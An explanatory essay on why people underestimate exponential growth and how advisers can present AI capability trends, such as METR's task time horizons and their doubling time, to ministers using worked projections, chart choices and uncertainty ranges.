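Many trends in AI are easy to misread because they compound, so even an accurate figure may be of little use to a minister. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people read compounding figures, first with invented numbers and later with the spread of COVID-19. Experiments on policymakers seem to be rare, and none of the experiments described here tested ministers or board members, or used a chart of AI progress.

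### Growth that looks slower than it is

An index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years is growing about 2.7-fold a year, and will be near 22,000 five years later if that rate continues. Timmers and Wagenaar give this example in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* and expect many readers to find the prediction hard to believe. They also summarise a 1975 experiment in which Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue such series by intuition. When a quantity multiplied by g each year, most people continued it roughly as if it multiplied by g^0.2 if they saw numbers, and by g^0.04 if they saw a graph.

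By that formula, a reader of the five numbers would expect the index to reach about 400, not 22,000. METR's central estimate is that time horizon grows tenfold a year. Readers would perceive that as growth of 58% a year in a table and 10% a year in a graph.

In a study by Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), 521 people extended straight trends on scatterplots accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, as they are on charts of AI models. Showing people more past data doesn't help, as Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978).

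The bias persists when the numbers matter to people. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a March 2020 survey in which Americans guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had not simply underestimated the size of the outbreak.

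In another of these experiments, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. One group made only that forecast. The other first estimated the number at four points along the way, and its final forecasts were 173% higher than the first group's.

A briefing can use the same steps. If a time horizon is 40 hours in late November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 80 hours in March 2027, 160 in late June and 320 in October. These steps make a projection more vivid whether or not the trend holds, so the briefing should also warn that it may not.

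The way a briefing states growth also matters. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, described an outbreak that started with 974 cases to 459 Swiss university students, none studying science or technology. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. Some had to estimate how many cases there would be in 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million.

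| Question | Share who underestimated growth, told "26% a day" | Told "doubles every 3 days" |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases in 30 days? (about 1 million) | 90% | 67% |
| How long until 1 million cases? (30 days) | 42% | 21% |

On the first question, the median answer was 15,000 cases among students who had read the daily rate and 256,000 among those who had read the doubling time. On the second, the median answer was exactly right in both groups. For AI, this is a reason to ask when models will manage a year-long task rather than how long their tasks will be in a year.

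People extrapolate a falling series more accurately than a rising one. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students shrinking numbers, the best quarter of the predictions were about right, and the typical error was much smaller than in the earlier experiment with growing numbers. The improvement was smaller when the series was shown as a graph. A briefing might therefore show the falling price of one fixed task instead of the growing amount of work a fixed budget buys.

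Officials are probably susceptible to the bias too. Teichman and Zamir (2022) devote part of a law article to counteracting it in policymakers. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work in which even mathematically sophisticated people underestimated growth, and those who knew least about growth were especially confident in their wrong forecasts.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, such as 10, 20 and 30 hours. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, such as 1, 10 and 100 hours, so steady exponential growth forms a straight line. (Musk's chart had no vertical axis, so a reader couldn't tell which kind it was.)

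In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a chart of the country's COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). They then asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. According to their summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 84% of people who saw the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. Both groups were about equally confident.

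Some people may have known the answer from the news, but they couldn't have for an invented disease. In that case, the study's regression results imply that about 92% answered correctly with the linear chart and only 10% with the logarithmic one. That is much worse than guessing, so the logarithmic chart must have misled people. They probably saw the curve flatten and thought fewer people were dying.

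Romano and colleagues also report that the axis changed people's policy preferences, but the evidence for this is weaker. The two groups' answers on closing businesses, wearing masks and a tax to pay for masks hardly differed until the researchers adjusted for answers to other questions. People answered some of those questions after seeing the chart, so it could have influenced those answers too. A Canadian study found no effect of the axis at all.

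Both groups also forecast too many deaths a week ahead. Deaths rose by about 15,000 that week, while the average forecast was a rise of 24,000 with the linear chart and 32,000 with the logarithmic one. People may overestimate growth when it is already slowing, so an adviser can't correct for bias by assuming that an audience always underestimates it.

Linear charts are not simply better than logarithmic ones. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 Lithuanian students invented case numbers for three countries, plotted on either a linear or a logarithmic axis.

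| Task | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value off the chart | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path another was likely to follow | 60% | 96% |

In one study, a linear axis was better for describing past growth and a logarithmic axis was better for predicting future growth. Computer science students did no better than language students. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), an experiment with 122 people, likewise found that forecasts were far too low with linear charts and nearly correct with logarithmic ones.

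Readers are likely to make the same mistakes with a chart of time horizons. On a logarithmic axis, the point halfway between 10 and 100 hours is about 32 hours, but many readers will take it for about 50. A straight line on this axis may also look like steady, unremarkable progress. On a linear axis, the models of 2023, with horizons of minutes, all lie along the bottom, which makes the progress of the latest models look sudden.

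A briefing that shows both charts side by side, with the hours written next to a few points, lets readers use each for what it does well. This is a reasonable but untested inference, since each person in these experiments saw only one kind of axis. Romano and colleagues considered testing both together but decided to use larger groups instead. An adviser with room for only one chart should use the linear chart to show what has changed, or the logarithmic chart to show where the trend is heading.

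### One doubling time, many futures

METR estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Growth over any period is 2 raised to the number of doublings in that period. At the central estimate, twelve months contains about 3.33 doublings, which gives roughly tenfold growth.

| Period | Doubling every 4.9 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2.1 months |
|---|---|---|---|
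| 6 months | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 7.2 times |
| 12 months | 5.5 times | 10 times | 52 times |
| 24 months | 30 times | 102 times | 2,760 times |

If models can now do a task that takes a working week, in a year they would be able to do one that takes five and a half weeks, ten weeks or a full year, depending on the column. After two years, the highest projection is more than 90 times the lowest.

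The interval extends about a month and a half on either side of the central estimate, but the resulting growth projections are lopsided. Over a year, a doubling time of 4.9 months instead of 3.6 roughly halves the growth, while one of 2.1 months multiplies it by five. A minister who hears "3.6 months, give or take one and a half" will probably assume that the growth projection could be too high or too low by the same amount.

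Asking when models will reach a given task length gives numbers that are easier to use. Going from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, is a 50-fold increase, which takes 5.6 doublings. Models would get there in about 12, 20 or 28 months, depending on the doubling time. Most people can plan with a range of 12 to 28 months, but few can plan with a range of 30 to 2,760 times, even though both express the same uncertainty.

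### Watching the slope

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's explainer for policymakers, recommends watching the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. Estimates for single models are noisy, but if the exponential trend continues, it doesn't matter much whether the best model's time horizon is really 12 hours or 16.

Fox is right about the noise. Errors in the human times don't change the slope if they affect all tasks equally, but they do if they grow with the length of the task.

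The slope also depends on how models are tested. AISI's trend in cyber attack became about 60% steeper when AISI gave models more tokens, and Fox notes that the speed-up since 2024 is less clear on the version of METR's chart that requires 80% success. A briefing that cites a slope therefore has to state the token budget and success rate used to measure it.

Forecasts also depend on the period used to measure growth. Fox describes task length doubling every 7 months over the whole chart and about every 3.5 months since 2024. Using the slower rate, Fox projects week-long tasks in 2028 and year-long tasks in 2031. Those dates fit a 168-hour week, but METR measures working time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, task length would reach a 40-hour week in about February 2027 at the slower rate and in August 2026 at the faster one. METR reported tasks of about that length in November 2026.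 A reader relying on the slower rate would have expected them about three months later, and one who took Fox's 2028 date to mean a working week would have expected them more than a year later.

The slope may change. It already did once, when reasoning models arrived, and it could fall if developers run short of compute or of tasks that a computer can grade. The COVID-19 forecasts that overshot were made when exponential growth had begun to slow.

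The current level matters even if the growth rate holds. ErnestScribbler, reanalysing METR's human times, considered it possible that the level is off by a factor of 2.3. An error that size equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months at METR's central estimate. Uncertainty about the doubling time shifts the forecast date by about as much for a task length eight to ten times the present one. For shorter task lengths, the error in the level matters more. A ministry deciding whether to strengthen a network this winter mainly needs to know what attackers can do now, while one planning a five-year training programme should give more weight to the growth rate and the chance that it will change.

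### Whether a range costs trust

Advisers may leave out ranges because they fear that uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some people read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others read the same estimate with either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that it was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. Other groups read similar texts about tigers and global temperature.

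Averaged over the topics, people rated their trust in the number at 4.5 out of 7 when uncertainty wasn't mentioned, 4.3 when it was given as a range and 3.5 when it was described in a vague sentence. Only the sentence made a statistically significant difference. Across all four experiments, a range slightly reduced trust in the number, but much less than a vague sentence did, and it barely affected trust in the people who produced the number. The result was similar for migration, a contested subject, whatever people already thought about it.

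In a field test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw an article about a rise in unemployment to 3.9%. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem less certain without reducing trust in it or in the statisticians. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make the figure seem less certain or reduce trust, so a briefing that relies on that word will probably not convey any uncertainty.

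These figures describe the present, while many AI figures are projections. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries and found similar results, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They then showed 2,309 people in the UK current or predicted COVID-19 deaths, and including a range had little effect on trust in either case. A minority may still react badly. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites work in which 25–49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of the opposite.

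The format of the range may matter too. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, trust in the number fell when people saw only a range or a figure with a plus-or-minus sign, but not when they saw the figure followed by its range. That result favours writing an estimate as "3.6 months (between 2.1 and 4.9)".

Readers may still not notice how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people found the number about equally uncertain. A minister could therefore treat METR's interval as no more important than a margin of a tenth of a point on the unemployment rate. Briefers can address this by stating what each end would mean, such as AI reaching year-long tasks 12 months from now or 28 months from now.

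### Three official formats

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rate AI on five levels in each of nine areas, such as language and vision, and describe each level in words instead of giving growth rates. A minister can understand these descriptions without having to interpret a growth curve. But the levels only rank capability. They don't show how far apart two levels are, and AI can improve a great deal within one of them. The format therefore works well for explaining what AI can do, but it is a poor guide to how soon AI will do more.

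The International AI Safety Report 2026 surveys research on AI's abilities and risks. According to Fox, the report uses METR's chart as a key reference and concluded that capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to track them. That warning is useful, but it has no number attached, and in the experiments, unquantified caveats of this kind lowered trust. An adviser who repeats it in a briefing should add a figure, such as the 16-hour limit above which METR said in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons.

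AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, from late 2025, sorts cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from apprentice to expert, and estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every eight months. This is closest to what the experiments support, because it pairs a doubling time with a description of the work being measured. Briefings also need dates for such estimates, since AISI later put the doubling time at 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

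### Wording for a minister

Example tasks help readers understand what a number refers to, but they shouldn't be expected to correct a reader's sense of growth. Lammers and colleagues mention that people underestimated exponential growth even when researchers described it as duckweed spreading over a pond. A briefing therefore needs an example and a worked projection, and might put them like this:

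"In November 2026, METR found that the best AI models could finish software tasks with checkable results that take a skilled person about a working week. The length of these tasks has been doubling about every 3.6 months (between 2.1 and 4.9 months). If that continues, models will be able to finish year-long tasks between late 2027 and early 2029. The trend has sped up before and could also slow down."

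One real task from the test should follow, with the time a person took to do it, or an estimate labelled as one. Nobody has tested this wording on ministers. An adviser can show it to a few colleagues from outside the field, then ask how long a task they expect AI to manage a year from now. If their answers fall well outside five weeks to a year, the wording needs more work.
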